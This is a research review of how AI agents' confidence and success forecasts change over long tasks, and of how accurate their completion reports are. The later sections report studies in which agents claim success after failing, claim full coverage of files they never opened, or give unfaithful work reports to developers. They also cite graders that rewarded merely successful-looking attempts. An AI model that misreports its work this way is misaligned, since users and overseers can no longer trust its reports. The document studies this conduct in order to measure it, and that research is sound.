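Lin and colleagues recommend that a monitor for live runs check at a fixed step or a fixed share of a known step limit. *Continue or Restart?* (2026), a study of failure prediction in coding agents, instead makes its main check when the record of a run reaches 20,000 tokens (the short pieces of text that models process). By then the agents have done a good deal of work, but nearly all the runs are still going, so the comparison loses few of them.

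## Separating length from difficulty and from which runs survive

An agent can appear to grow more overconfident during its runs without changing its forecast. Suppose it makes 100 runs and forecasts a 60% chance of success at every step. Fifty runs end by step 10, and 45 of them succeed. The other 50 reach step 40, and 15 of them succeed.

| Runs counted | Forecast | Success rate | Signed gap |
|---|---|---|---|
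| All 100, at step 1 | 60% | 60% | 0.00 |
| The 50 that end by step 10 | 60% | 90% | −0.30 |
| The 50 still going at step 40 | 60% | 30% | +0.30 |

A graph by step number would show the gap growing from zero to +0.30, even though the agent never became more confident, because the runs that were going well ended first. The gap would be zero throughout if the researcher either carried forward the last forecast of each finished run, as Barkan and colleagues did, or compared runs at the same fraction of their length.

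The agent is still making a mistake, though. At step 1 it could not know whether the run would be short or long, so 60% was the right forecast. At step 40 it can count its steps, and only 30% of runs that get this far succeed. It should have lowered its forecast to 30% once it passed step 10. If it had also raised its forecast to 90% at the end of each short run, its final forecasts would still have averaged 60%, but their Brier score would have improved from 0.24 to 0.15. A user who knows the agent's record can make the same correction from the step count alone.

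The 7B model that Hathidara tested on household tasks behaved similarly, with a growing gap but an unchanged average forecast. The 14B model's average forecast did fall, from 65% over its first three steps to 53% over all steps. But the share of steps that belonged to successful runs fell from 29% to 11%, so its gap still grew from +0.36 to +0.42. These averages weight every step equally, so a long failed run affects them far more than a short successful one.

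### One set of forecasts, sorted two ways

The HotpotQA forecasts that Lin and colleagues collected look underconfident at step 1 but overconfident in the first quarter of the run. The results differ because the two groups include different runs. Step 1 of a three-step run is already a third of the way through it, so runs that short are counted at step 1 but not in the first quarter.

| Length of run | Number of runs | Quarter that contains step 1 |
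|---|---|---|
| 1 step | 1 | Last |
| 2 steps | 43 | Second |
| 3 steps | 201 | Second |
| 4 to 6 steps | 55 | First |

The agent succeeded on 35% of the 55 longest runs and 73% of the others. Its average forecast at step 1 was 49%. If that was its average for both groups, it was overconfident by 14 percentage points on the long runs and underconfident by 24 on the rest. Sorting forecasts by step number combines the two groups, while sorting by the fraction of the run completed leaves only the long runs in the first quarter.

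However, selection cannot explain all of the rise in confidence. Between steps 1 and 3, the average forecast rose from 49% to 84%, and 44 runs ended. Even if the agent had forecast 0% for all 44 at step 1, the other 256 would have averaged only 57% at that step, so their average must have risen by step 3.

### How much of the conflict comes from sorting

The main studies that follow forecasts through a run differ in more than how they sort them.

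| Study | Runs in each average | Who forecasts | Gap during the run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lin and colleagues | Those still going at that step | The working agent | Grows |
| Barkan and colleagues, Sonnet models | All, with last forecasts carried forward | The working agent | Grows |
| Kaddour and colleagues | All, at 25%, 50% and 75% | A second agent | Shrinks |
| Li and colleagues | Those with at least 11 steps | The working agent, mostly about the current step | Shrinks between halfway and the end |

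Differences in which runs survive could explain much of the disagreement between the first study and the last two, because the gap among the remaining runs can grow even as forecasts fall, as it did after step 3 on HotpotQA.

This explanation is much weaker for the Sonnet models. Barkan and colleagues and Kaddour and colleagues all kept every run in every average, yet their gaps moved in opposite directions. If an agent's forecasts rise steadily in every run, or fall steadily in every run, the average does the same under both methods. The methods can disagree only if forecasts change direction during a run.

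An agent might put its chance of success at 70% at the start, lower it to 50% three quarters of the way through, and raise it to 90% when it is ready to submit. Checks at 25%, 50% and 75% of the run would miss that final jump, while carrying forward the last forecast would preserve it at every later step. Replotting the Sonnet models' forecasts by fraction of the run completed would show whether this happened.

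Other differences between the two studies seem at least as likely to matter. The Sonnet models judged their own work and could see their earlier forecasts, whereas Kaddour and colleagues had a separate agent read the record. The tasks and models also differed. The model matters, since GPT-4o became less overconfident under the same procedure in which the Sonnet models became more overconfident.

There is also some evidence that producing an answer raises confidence even on single questions. Barkan and colleagues cite two earlier studies, one by Xu and colleagues and one by Cash and colleagues, that each found many language models were more overconfident after answering than before. No runs could drop out of those comparisons, so the Sonnet models' rising forecasts may be the same effect over a longer task.

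### Hard tasks and long tasks

Even in a comparison that keeps every run, an effect of difficulty can look like an effect of length. People tend to be overconfident on hard questions and underconfident on easy ones, a pattern called the hard–easy effect, which Sarah Lichtenstein and Baruch Fischhoff reported in 1977. If longer tasks are harder, an agent with the same tendency will be more overconfident on them even if length itself has no effect.

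Some of the effect may be a statistical artefact, as Peter Juslin, Anders Winman and Henrik Olsson argued in 2000. One source is chance. Suppose an agent has exactly a 60% chance of success on every task, always forecasts 60%, and attempts each task ten times. It will succeed four times or fewer on about one task in six, and eight or more on another sixth of the tasks. A researcher who labels these tasks "hard" and "easy" will find average gaps of +0.24 and −0.23, although all the tasks are equally difficult and every forecast is right. Measuring difficulty from a separate set of attempts avoids this problem.

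Incomplete information is another source, and a separate set of attempts does not remove it. Suppose half of the tasks have a 90% chance of success and the other half 30%, and the agent can't tell them apart before it starts. Its best forecast is 60% for every task. This forecast is perfectly calibrated overall, but it is 30 points too high on the hard tasks and 30 points too low on the easy ones, the same numbers as in the example of the 100 runs. So if forecasts made at the start show a gap between short and long tasks, the reason may be only that the agent could not tell which tasks were hard. The same gap at step 40 is harder to explain this way, because by then the agent has seen how the work is going.

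Language models' calibration may depend less on difficulty than people's does. According to Barkan and colleagues, Xu and colleagues found this on multiple-choice questions. Those were single questions, so it is unclear whether the same holds for agents.

Longer tasks tend to be harder. In the household experiment by Lin and colleagues, Qwen's runs on the easiest type of task averaged 16 steps and 97% succeeded, compared with 46 steps and 14% on the hardest type. The forecasts at step 40 therefore came largely from harder tasks than the forecasts at step 5 did, which could widen the gap by itself.

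Failed runs are also longer on software tasks. *Understanding Code Agent Behaviour* (2025) found that three coding agents' failed runs were 12.6% to 82.5% longer than their successful ones, depending on the agent and the benchmark. *Beyond Resolution Rates* (2026) found the same direction of difference for all 19 agents it compared. But every agent also took more steps on harder tasks. In comparisons of different agents on the same task, those that succeeded had taken more steps than those that failed.

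This reversal means that a long run can indicate a hard task or a thorough agent. For example, agents that spent more steps checking their work tended to succeed more often. Neither comparison isolates the effect of length, because task difficulty varies in one and agent ability varies in the other. Isolating it requires repeated attempts by one agent at the same task.

### Comparing attempts at the same task

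Hathidara's evaluation protocol, published in October 2026, uses such repeated attempts. It calculates AUROC in four ways, each limiting which steps can be compared. The table gives the 7B model's results over all steps and those of a baseline that ignores the agent's forecast and ranks earlier steps above later ones.

| Comparison | Steps compared | What can raise AUROC | Forecast | Step number |
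|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pooled | Any step of a successful run with any step of a failed one | Easy tasks, a good attempt, or position in the run | 0.740 | 0.817 |
| Between-task | The same, but with each forecast replaced by its task's average | Mostly easy tasks | 0.884 | – |
| Within-task | Steps from successful and failed attempts at one task | A good attempt or position in the run | 0.651 | 0.750 |
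| Depth-matched | Attempts at one task, at the same step number | A good attempt | 0.633 | 0.500 |

Even among attempts at the same task, the step number predicts the outcome better than the forecast does, because failed attempts last longer. This advantage disappears only when the two attempts being compared are at the same step.

Early in a run, the agents' forecasts predicted well which tasks they would solve, but predicted little or nothing about which attempts at a given task would succeed. Over the first three steps, before position can matter much, between-task AUROC was 0.825 for the 7B model and 0.830 for the 14B model. Within-task AUROC over those steps was 0.606 (0.515 to 0.696) for the 7B model and 0.456 (0.395 to 0.519) for the 14B model.

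In a small check of 64 tasks with random sampling turned off, Hathidara found that the 7B model forecast exactly 50% at the first step of every task. Its forecasts began to differ between easy and hard tasks only after the environment had responded.

The within-task results come from few tasks. Attempts can be compared only on tasks that the agent solved in some attempts and failed in others. For the 7B model over the first three steps, 20 of the 128 tasks met this condition. These tasks are of middling difficulty for the agent, so the results may not hold for tasks it nearly always solves or fails.

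Another test by Hathidara shows how misleading a pooled AUROC can be. A simple statistical model predicted success in recorded runs using only the step number and the length of the agent's output, not the forecasts. Its AUROC was 0.787 on ALFWorld, 0.855 on the text-adventure environment TextWorld and 0.799 on WebShop, a simulated online shop. Those figures come from agents trained to give better forecasts, but the results were similar for agents without that training (0.769, 0.849 and 0.858).

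The untrained agent's forecasts had AUROCs of 0.517, 0.578 and 0.462. After Hathidara removed the part that step number and output length could predict, the AUROCs were 0.534, 0.479 and 0.509, which is close to guessing. A study that pools all steps and reports an AUROC of 0.8 may therefore have measured little more than run length.

This protocol measures ranking, and applying it to the signed gap takes extra care. Comparing forecasts for the same task at steps 5 and 40 removes differences in difficulty between tasks, but the runs that succeeded quickly have dropped out by step 40. Lin and colleagues also had repeated attempts at the same household games, but they used them to study errors instead of the gap. When they counted a step as correct only if it brought the agent closer to its goal, a correct step was more likely in attempts with no earlier error. For Qwen, the correlation was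 0.395 (0.304 to 0.478), but it was only 0.035 when any step that did no damage counted as correct. The result under the stricter definition suggests that attempts at one game go well or badly for reasons other than its difficulty, so the growing gap on ALFWorld probably reflects both hard games and bad attempts.

### Poor forecasts with respectable scores

Common ways of scoring forecasts can also conceal how the forecasts change during a run. Raghu, Pandey and Pandey give two examples, both using one model, Gemma 4 31B, in *Evaluator Failure Modes in Agentic Uncertainty Quantification*, a paper from a workshop at the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML). Their longer paper, *Proper Scoring Rules for Agentic Uncertainty Quantification* (2026), has the details.

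On 201 customer-service runs from τ²-bench, nearly all of the model's forecasts were 90%, 95% or 100%. Adjusting them with a simple curve fitted to outcomes from other runs changed AUROC by only 0.01, because the order of the forecasts stayed almost the same. The log score, which is the logarithm of the probability a forecast gave to what happened, improved by 5.67. Before the adjustment, the forecasts scored far worse than always stating the average success rate, and afterwards they scored only 0.008 better. Failed runs with forecasts of 100% could account for much of the improvement, because the log score has no limit on the penalty for a confident mistake, but the original forecasts were clearly unusable as probabilities.

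In the other example, Raghu and colleagues excluded 192 of 500 WebShop runs because the agent's output was malformed. Of the remaining 308, 163 finished and 145 hit the step limit. The unfinished runs were three times as long, at 30 steps against 10, but the average forecast differed by less than one percentage point between the two groups. Scoring only finished runs would have discarded the longest runs, which made up 47% of the 308.

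Discarding unfinished runs can reverse the apparent error. If the agent that always forecasts 60% had a 30-step limit and the researcher dropped every run that hit it, only the short runs would remain, and the agent would look underconfident by 0.30.

Some studies reduce a run to one number by averaging the agent's forecasts and calculating the Brier score of that average, which can reward overconfidence late in the run. Suppose the evidence supports a forecast of 50% at the first of two steps and 80% at the second. An agent that gives those forecasts has an average of 65% and an expected Brier score of 0.183. If it said 100% at the second step instead, its average would be 75% and its expected score would improve to 0.163.

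Raghu and colleagues instead score the forecast at every step against the final outcome and add up the weighted scores:

total score = Σ wₜ S(Fₜ, Y)

Here Fₜ is the forecast at step t, Y is 1 for success and 0 for failure, S is a scoring rule, such as the log score, that rewards honest probabilities, and wₜ is the weight given to step t. They prove that honest forecasts get the best expected total score, provided the weights are fixed in advance.

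Their experiments do not fully meet that condition, because the weights depend on each run's final length. The default weight for step 1 is 2/(T + 1), where T is that length. If the short runs in the 100-run example all last 10 steps and the long ones 40, step 1 counts nearly four times as much in the short runs, which mostly succeed. The forecast with the best expected score at step 1 is then 77%, although the true chance of success is 60%. Basing the weights on the step limit instead of the final length would solve this.

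### An experiment that would isolate length

To test whether length itself causes overconfidence, researchers need short and long tasks with the same overall chance of success. They could build these tasks from small, interchangeable parts, such as independent database queries, and count a task as solved only if every part is correct.

| Task | Parts | Chance of getting each part right | Chance of success |
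|---|---|---|---|
| Short, easy parts | 10 | 99% | 90% |
| Short, hard parts | 10 | 91.3% | 40% |
| Long, easy parts | 90 | 99% | 40% |

The agent would forecast its success before starting each task. If it is more overconfident on the long tasks than on the short, easy ones, the cause could be their length or their lower chance of success. The short tasks with hard parts separate these explanations. If the agent overestimates its success as much on them as on the long tasks, the low chance of success is enough to explain the overconfidence. If it overestimates more on the long tasks, length itself adds to the overconfidence, perhaps because the agent underestimates how quickly small risks add up.

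The researchers would have to measure success rates on whole tasks instead of calculating them from the parts, because agents can become less accurate as a task goes on. They could then adjust the hard parts until the two success rates matched. Detecting a difference of 0.10 between two gaps would take about 400 runs of each kind, four times as many as Kaddour and colleagues had for each model.

Testing whether an agent becomes overconfident as it works requires a different comparison. Researchers could save a copy of the run at preset steps, ask for a forecast in the copy so that the question doesn't affect the work, and restart the agent many times from the same point. The share of restarts that succeed estimates the true chance of success from that point, which Raghu and colleagues define as the correct forecast. Each forecast would then be compared with the chance of success from its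 own point, so it would no longer matter which other runs had ended. With 50 restarts, each estimate would be accurate to within about 14 percentage points, and the errors would largely cancel across many estimates.

The same method could test whether a long history raises confidence by itself. One copy of the agent would continue with the full record of its work, and another with a short summary. Both would have the same files and the same work left to do. Researchers would compare each copy's forecast with its own success rate after restarting, because a long record might also make the agent worse at the task. If the copy with the full record overestimated its chances by more, the length of the history would be the likely cause, though the summary might also have affected the forecast by leaving out warning signs or drawing attention to them.

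Restarting is practical only where researchers can restore everything the agent has changed. Lin and colleagues note that a run that sends a message or deletes a file changes the environment each time it is repeated, so researchers would have to run the experiment in simulators and sealed-off copies of software projects.

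## What agents report when they stop

Most users read an agent's closing message, in which it usually reports whether the task is done, and never ask it for a probability. This report is harder to score than a forecast, because the agent has to choose between "done" and "not done" however sure it is. An agent that correctly estimated a 60% chance of success on every run might still report success each time, and it would then be wrong in 40% of its runs without being overconfident.

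### Two ways to count false reports

Some researchers measure the share of failures that an agent reports as successes, which describes how it behaves when things go wrong. Others measure the share of its success reports that are false, which tells a user how far to trust the word "done". The two are linked:

share of success reports that are false = fr / (fr + (1 − f)s)

Here f is the share of runs that fail, r is the share of failures the agent reports as successes, and s is the share of successes it reports as successes. The table is for an agent that reports success after 60% of its failures and all of its successes.

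| Failures in 100 runs | False success reports | True success reports | Share of success reports that are false |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 6 | 90 | 6% |
| 50 | 30 | 50 | 38% |
| 80 | 48 | 20 | 71% |

The agent reports its results the same way in every row. If it fails more often on longer tasks, its success reports on those tasks will be less reliable, even if task length doesn't affect how it reports.

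An experiment on simulated websites comes close to showing this with real agents. In *Constructing Challenging Browser-Use Tasks by Controlled Environment Interventions*, Yin, Guan and colleagues (2026) ran 519 tasks twice, once on a normal site and once on a site with an added problem, such as a decoy product, a temporary error, or a "Saved" message for a change the server never stored. The instruction and the test for success stayed the same, and a competent user could work around every problem.

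Four of the six agents that read web pages as text ended 99–100% of their runs on the altered sites with a completion action, the command that sends a final message and stops the run.

| Agent | Runs that failed, normal sites | Runs that failed, altered sites | Completion actions that followed a failure, altered sites |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 28% | 56% | 54% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 37% | 57% | 57% |
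| GPT-5.4 | 39% | 65% | 65% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 67% | 85% | 85% |

The last two columns nearly match because these agents ended almost every altered run with a completion action, whether or not they had succeeded. If they also did so on the normal sites, the share of Gemini 3.1 Pro's completion actions that followed a failure would have risen from 28% on the normal sites to 54% on the altered ones without any change in its behaviour. The other two agents, Claude Opus 4.7 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, used the completion action in only about 65% of altered runs, but 55% and 58% of the runs they ended that way still failed.

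An agent can take a completion action without claiming success, so these figures may overstate the number of false claims. Yin and colleagues also searched each agent's final reasoning for words such as "saved" or "completed". In 62% of the failures they classified for the six agents, the agent took a completion action and used one of these words even though a change was missing.

The choice of rate matters even more when comparing benchmarks. In *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure*, Advani (2026) studied runs from two benchmarks. In AppWorld, agents write code to operate simulated personal apps, such as those for payments, music and shopping, and some agents record "success" or "fail" in a database when they stop. In τ²-bench, agents deal with simulated customers, and Advani classified the closing messages of failed runs by searching for phrases such as "has been processed".

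| | AppWorld | τ²-bench |
|---|---|---|
| Runs that failed | 76% | 18% |
| Failures reported as successes | 75.8% | 36% |
| Success reports that were false | 71% | about 7% |

The AppWorld column covers only runs in which the agent recorded a status. The last row is calculated from the published totals and assumes, for τ²-bench, that every successful run ended with a claim of success. The share of failures reported as successes is about twice as high on AppWorld as on τ²-bench. The share of success reports that were false is about ten times as high, mostly because the AppWorld agents failed much more often.

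The AppWorld models are from the GPT-4o era and the τ²-bench models are newer, so this comparison does not isolate the effect of the kind of task. The 36% may also be too low, because the phrase search could not classify another 21% of failures. When the AppWorld agents did report failure, they were right all 454 times.

### Harder tasks and the cost of doing the work

On AppWorld, agents reported 88.2% of their failures as successes at the easiest of three difficulty levels, 76.0% at the middle level and 70.1% at the hardest. Advani suggests that agents on easy tasks claim success after very little exploration.

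In *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026) make an argument that seems to support the opposite conclusion. On easy tasks, doing the work and reporting it usually go together. As tasks become harder or more tedious, doing the work takes more effort, while claiming to have done it still takes little.

In their benchmark, OverclaimBench, agents review 100 to 519 files, for example to find security problems in a billing service or check a collection of mathematical proofs. All the files fit within each proprietary model's context window, the amount of text it can handle at once. The researchers counted a file as covered if even one line unique to it appeared in the output of the agent's tools. They tested twelve models in 1,140 runs.

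Agents left at least one file unopened in 67.9% of runs. In 52.8% of these incomplete reviews, the agent explicitly claimed full coverage, and in another 27.5% it did not disclose the unopened files. Together, these misleading reports made up 80.4% of incomplete reviews, ranging from 59% to 96% across models. Even if every agent that opened all the files said so, at least 53% of the claims of full coverage were false.

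The researchers had planted defects in the files. Agents that falsely claimed full coverage missed 58% of them, compared with 32% for agents that had covered every file. Agents that reported their reviews were incomplete missed 77%, but their users knew that the reviews had gaps.

Both findings can hold because they concern different things. Advani's is about what agents say after they fail. The argument about cost also concerns how often agents leave work unfinished. A rise in unfinished work can make success reports less reliable even if agents admit a larger share of their failures. Suppose an AppWorld agent failed 50% of the easiest tasks and 80% of the hardest, and reported success whenever it succeeded. With Advani's rates, 47% of its success reports would be false on the easiest tasks and 74% on the hardest. A rise in the failure rate from 50% to 56% would be enough to cancel out the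 agent's greater honesty about failure on the hardest tasks.

The failures also differ because an AppWorld agent may not know that it has failed, whereas an agent that never opened a file has the evidence in its own record. In addition, about 30% of runs by the agents in Advani's AppWorld analysis stopped without recording any status. If those silent failures were more common on hard tasks, the runs Advani could count may not be a fair sample of hard failures, which may partly explain AppWorld's pattern.

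The cost argument is untested. Smyth and colleagues propose it to explain their results, but they did not vary the cost of a review while keeping everything else the same.

In one experiment, the two rates moved in opposite directions. Six of the models repeated the reviews under instructions either to do all the work themselves or to delegate much of it to subagents, which the main agent starts and directs.

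| | Subagents prohibited | Subagents required |
|---|---|---|
| Incomplete reviews | 57% | 33% |
| Incomplete reviews with misleading reports | 81% | 94% |
| All reviews with misleading reports | 46% | 31% |

Delegation reduced the number of misleading reports because more reviews were complete. But when a review was still incomplete, the report was more likely to be misleading. One possible reason is that the main agent didn't know what its subagents had skipped. Another is that the two instructions left different reviews incomplete.

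### Where researchers measured length

None of this shows that longer tasks themselves cause more false reports. OverclaimBench includes reviews of very different sizes, but Smyth and colleagues did not report an effect of size, and their larger reviews also differed in subject and file type. They found that agents that had read less than a tenth of the material claimed a complete review about as often as those that had read nearly all of it.

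Advani counted the calls that agents made to the simulated apps. On the easiest AppWorld tasks, failed runs that ended in a false report of success averaged 23 calls, while those that ended in an honest report of failure averaged 37. On hard tasks, the runs with false reports were longer, averaging 51 calls compared with 34 for those with honest reports. This pattern fits neither a simple tendency to quit early nor a tendency to become more confident with every step.

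In the website experiment, Yin and colleagues compared the lengths of successful and failed runs on tasks where the agent had to abandon a blocked route and try another. Failed runs were longer for five of the six text-based agents, and the average difference across all six was 2.4 steps. This shows that agents often struggled before failing, but not whether longer runs ended in more false reports.

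Chen, Fang and colleagues (2026) made a more direct comparison in simulated homes. In *Done, But Not Sure*, they separately scored whether an agent completed its task and whether it then reported the result correctly. The agents saw only what was in front of them and got no message about whether an action had worked. Short tasks, such as finding an object, had limits of 5 to 20 steps. Longer tasks, such as fetching an object and putting it somewhere, had limits of 25 to 40.

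| | Short tasks completed | Of these, reported correctly | Longer tasks completed | Of these, reported correctly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 270 of 375 | 269 | 188 of 500 | 182 |
| GPT-5.4 | 150 of 375 | 147 | 26 of 500 | 10 |

These counts come from the published percentages and leave out a fourth type of short task, in which the agent only had to report an object's state. Gemini correctly reported nearly all its successes at both lengths. GPT-5.4 correctly reported 98% of its successes on short tasks but only 38% on longer ones, though it succeeded on just 26 of the longer tasks. The longer tasks also required more skills, so length may not be the cause.

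GPT-5.4 completed the task but did not correctly report it in 3 of 375 runs on shorter tasks and 16 of 500 on longer ones. The increase was small because the model completed so few of the longer tasks. Chen and colleagues warn that failures to complete a task can hide failures to report it. The missing reports are not evidence of overconfidence, because an agent that completes a task and then runs out of steps without saying so has made the opposite mistake from one that falsely reports success.

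Agents' reports during a task can also become less accurate as work continues. In the τ²-bench experiment, agents labelled the current stage of a support task. Wang and colleagues divided the middle stage, when the agent had changed something but not finished the task, into five equal parts.

| Model | Correct labels, first fifth of the middle stage | Correct labels, last fifth |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 30.5% | 5.1% |
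| GPT-5.5 | 21.7% | 7.3% |
| GPT-4.1 | 12.4% | 4.7% |

Runs with at least 15 labelled messages did even worse, but long runs often involved several faults. For these three models, every middle-stage label was wrong in 62% to 85% of runs on one family of multi-fault tasks, compared with 28% to 52% of runs on simpler service tasks. Longer runs may therefore have produced worse reports because the problems were more complicated.

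Most of the wrong labels were for an earlier stage than the agent had reached, so the decline mainly reflects agents understating their progress. GPT-6 Astra made no errors in the middle stage and showed no decline.

### Reports to real developers

Benchmarks usually reduce a report to success or failure, but developers read reports that make several claims. In *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, Yang, He and colleagues (2026) examined 435 reports from real conversations between developers and coding agents. They compared each claim with the agent's earlier actions and tool outputs. They found at least one claim that was false or went beyond the evidence in 37% of reports, and three or more in 13%.

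This 37% does not measure the share of failures reported as successes or the share of success reports that are false, because a report can misstate a number even when the task succeeded, and a report that describes a failure can be honest.

The researchers analysed 339 claims that agents admitted were wrong or unsupported after developers challenged them. Of these, 69% overstated success. In one case, an agent merged some changes, ran 225 tests, all of which passed, and reported "Done", but it had uploaded the result to the wrong repository. In another, an agent tested a plugin with a stand-in for the real program and assured the developer that the plugin would start normally, but it hung as soon as the developer tried it.

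A developer had to notice and object to each of these admitted claims, so they are not a random sample. They probably include too many errors that become obvious on use, such as a program that won't start, and too few that developers rarely check for. Developers sent an average of 4.3 further messages to deal with a disputed claim.

Yang and colleagues did not break down the errors by task length. Longer tasks could produce more faulty reports simply because there is more to describe. If each claim independently had an 8% chance of being wrong, a report with six claims would contain an error 39% of the time, and one with twenty claims 81% of the time. A study of task length would need to give the error rate per claim as well as per report.

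Asking another model whether the work is finished may not help much. Advani gave five models the records of τ²-bench runs and asked them to judge whether the agent had succeeded. Their best AUROC for separating false successes from real ones was 0.64. The judges tended to treat confident closing language as evidence of success, and that language was what made the agents' reports misleading.

Yang and colleagues had more success checking individual claims. Using a checklist based on common reporting errors, GPT-6 Astra found 87% of the faulty claims in real coding reports, and 91% of the claims it flagged were faulty. When asked only to look for unfaithful claims, it found 60% of them, and 79% of the claims it flagged were faulty.

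### Mistaken belief or trained habit

A false completion report might mean that the agent believes it has succeeded, which would be overconfidence in the usual sense. But the same report could come from an agent that training has taught to end its work with a claim of success, whatever it believes.

Some cases look like mistaken belief. In one run on a simulated shopping site, Gemini 3.1 Pro submitted a product return, received a forged confirmation and stopped at the fifth step without checking the order. The confirmation gave it some reason to believe that the return had gone through, but its instructions required it to verify the task before finishing, so the forgery does not fully excuse its report.

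Smyth and colleagues report that, in the proof reviews, some agents approved a faulty proof and restated its bad step in the correct form, as though they had read the argument they expected instead of the one in the file. The same agents said they had checked the proof line by line. The misreading could be an honest mistake, but their claim to have checked every line is harder to explain that way.

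Other evidence suggests that agents report success out of habit. Advani excluded two designs of AppWorld agent because they recorded success every time they finished, whatever the outcome. An automatic label like that is not evidence of what the agent believed. Smyth and colleagues suggest that training may reward convincing reports when the grader cannot tell whether the agent did the work. They cite OpenAI's explanation that graders had rewarded its o3 model for attempts that looked successful. Their experiment did not test whether such rewards caused the false claims on OverclaimBench.

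Agents may also label a task "completed" when they mean only that they have nothing left to do themselves. In a separate test with scripted conversations, Wang and colleagues removed a tool the agent needed and told it another system was responsible for the unfinished step. Across nine models, false completion labels rose from 6.2% to 64.4%, although the same work remained.

Reasoning records don't establish whether a model believes its false reports of success. Among the eight newer models on τ²-bench, Qwen3-Max-Thinking reported the largest share of its failures as successes, 79%. Advani found that the model often reasoned that an action should have worked instead of checking whether it had. This reasoning could have led the model to a false belief, or it could have justified a report the model was going to make anyway.

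Asking agents for a probability of success alongside the completion report would help show whether false reports of success come from mistaken belief. If an agent reported success but privately gave itself a 20% chance, mistaken belief would be a poor explanation. An estimate of 95% would fit mistaken belief better but wouldn't prove it, because any training that encouraged the agent to report success could also have raised its estimate.

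## Whether stronger models narrow the gap

A stronger model can narrow the gap just by succeeding more often. If it also judges its own chances better, its gap should be smaller than a weaker model's at the same success rate, or its forecasts should better separate the runs that succeed from those that fail.

METR's success curve shows how much a longer time horizon alone can narrow the gap. If the curve's slope is 1, an agent with a time horizon of h succeeds on h/(h + t) of the tasks that take a human time t. The table compares two agents that forecast an 80% chance of success on every task.

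| Task length | Success rate, 1-hour horizon | Signed gap | Success rate, 8-hour horizon | Signed gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 50% | +0.30 | 89% | −0.09 |
| 8 hours | 11% | +0.69 | 50% | +0.30 |
| 64 hours | 2% | +0.78 | 11% | +0.69 |

On an 8-hour task, the gap falls from +0.69 to +0.30 as the agent's horizon rises from 1 hour to 8. But the stronger agent's gap is +0.69 again on a 64-hour task, so if people give it jobs eight times as long, they will find it just as overconfident as the old one. Both agents have a gap of +0.30 on tasks where their success rate is 50%.

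### The same coding problems for every model

Barkan and colleagues asked Llama, GPT and Claude models to forecast their success on 1,140 Python problems from BigCodeBench, which models answer in a single step. They warned the models in the prompt that failing a problem after predicting success would be a very serious mistake, but all the models were still overconfident. Overconfidence fell steadily as general ability rose among the Claude models, but showed no trend among the Llama and GPT models.

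Every model faced the same problems, so the Claude models' gap may have shrunk partly because the stronger ones solved more of them. Their AUROC also tended to rise, which is better evidence of improving self-knowledge. It started low, though, and most Claude models still had a lower AUROC than several Llama and GPT models.

### Contracts with a fixed success rate

In their experiment with coding contracts, Barkan and colleagues removed the differences in success rate. They took 271 BigCodeBench problems that every model had solved and 193 that every model had failed, and used them to build 512 sequences of nine contracts, one for each possible order of solvable and unsolvable problems. Half the contracts were therefore solvable for every model, however strong it was. (For two models released later, the researchers replaced the problems that no longer fitted.)

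For each contract, the model stated its chance of success and decided whether to accept. If it accepted, it won a dollar for succeeding and lost a dollar for failing. It could see all its earlier contracts, but only the results of those it had accepted. A model that accepted everything would break even on average, while one that predicted its success perfectly would accept half the contracts and earn 50 cents per contract offered.

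All the models were still overconfident at the ninth contract. GPT-4.1 hardly changed its forecasts or decisions, and its profit stayed near zero. Claude Sonnet 3.5 lowered its forecasts somewhat and became much more selective. By the fifth contract it was accepting only about half of the contracts it was offered, and its profits had risen, although its AUROC had not improved. Profits also rose sharply for the other Sonnet models and GPT-4.5, though their AUROC improved only slightly.

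A model can raise its profits by being more cautious, without getting better at ranking contracts. A model that accepts 100 contracts, 50 of them solvable, makes nothing. If it accepts only contracts with a higher estimated chance of success, it might take 35 of the solvable ones and 15 of the others, and make $20. It could already partly tell the two kinds apart, but had not used that ability.

The models were also risk-averse. Someone who cared only about average profit would accept any contract with a better than even chance of success, but the models required a higher chance. A modest drop in their forecasts therefore led them to turn down many more contracts, which partly offset their overconfidence.

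More capable models tended to learn more from their failures, although Claude Opus 4 did worse than every Sonnet model. The instructions also told the models that failing an accepted contract meant they had been overconfident and should be more judicious, so some of their caution may have come from following instructions.

The experiment left out every problem that some models could solve and others could not, which limits what it can show about stronger models. On the remaining problems, a model could do well by recognising which ones were hard for models in general, without knowing anything about its own abilities.

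### Reasoning and model size

Barkan and colleagues switched reasoning off in both of these experiments. They left it on for some of the models working on real software issues, and those models forecast no better than the others.

Reasoning seems to help more on short questions. *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026) gave 15 models 200 multiple-choice questions and asked how confident they were in each answer. GPT-5's Brier score improved from 0.141 with low reasoning effort to 0.117 with the standard setting, but high effort (0.121) brought no further improvement. Larger models also scored better than smaller ones of the same generation.

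Newer models did not always score better. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, one of the most recent Google models in the test, had the worst Brier score, 0.367. Guessing at random and always stating 25% confidence would have scored 0.1875. Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 shared the best score, 0.103, though Claude Opus 4.6 was underconfident on all four types of question. A model can improve its Brier score by getting more answers right or by better judging which answers are right, so these scores do not measure self-knowledge alone.

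### A more accurate agent with worse forecasts

Lin and colleagues gave Gemini 3.1 Pro the same 300 HotpotQA questions, prompts and six-step limit that they had used with Qwen2.5-32B.

| | Qwen2.5-32B | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|
| Success rate | 65.7% | 71.7% |
| Average steps per run | 3.2 | 2.7 |
| ECE | 0.125 | 0.248 |
| Signed gap, early steps | −0.096 | +0.245 |
| Signed gap, late steps | +0.286 | +0.608 |

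Gemini succeeded more often than Qwen but was worse calibrated. Early in their runs, Gemini's forecasts of success averaged roughly 96% and Qwen's 56%, yet Gemini's success rate was only six points higher.

The ECE figures somewhat exaggerate the contrast, because Qwen's early underconfidence could partly cancel its late overconfidence. Gemini's errors had less chance to cancel because it was overconfident at every step. But Gemini's early gap alone (95% interval +0.194 to +0.297) shows that it was the more overconfident model at the start.

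Gemini's late gap is much less certain, since it is based on 13 forecasts and its interval runs from +0.333 to +0.843. From early to late steps, the gap grew by 0.363 for Gemini and 0.381 for Qwen. The gaps of the two smaller models on household tasks also grew by nearly equal amounts. The more successful model did not clearly avoid the growth in either pair.

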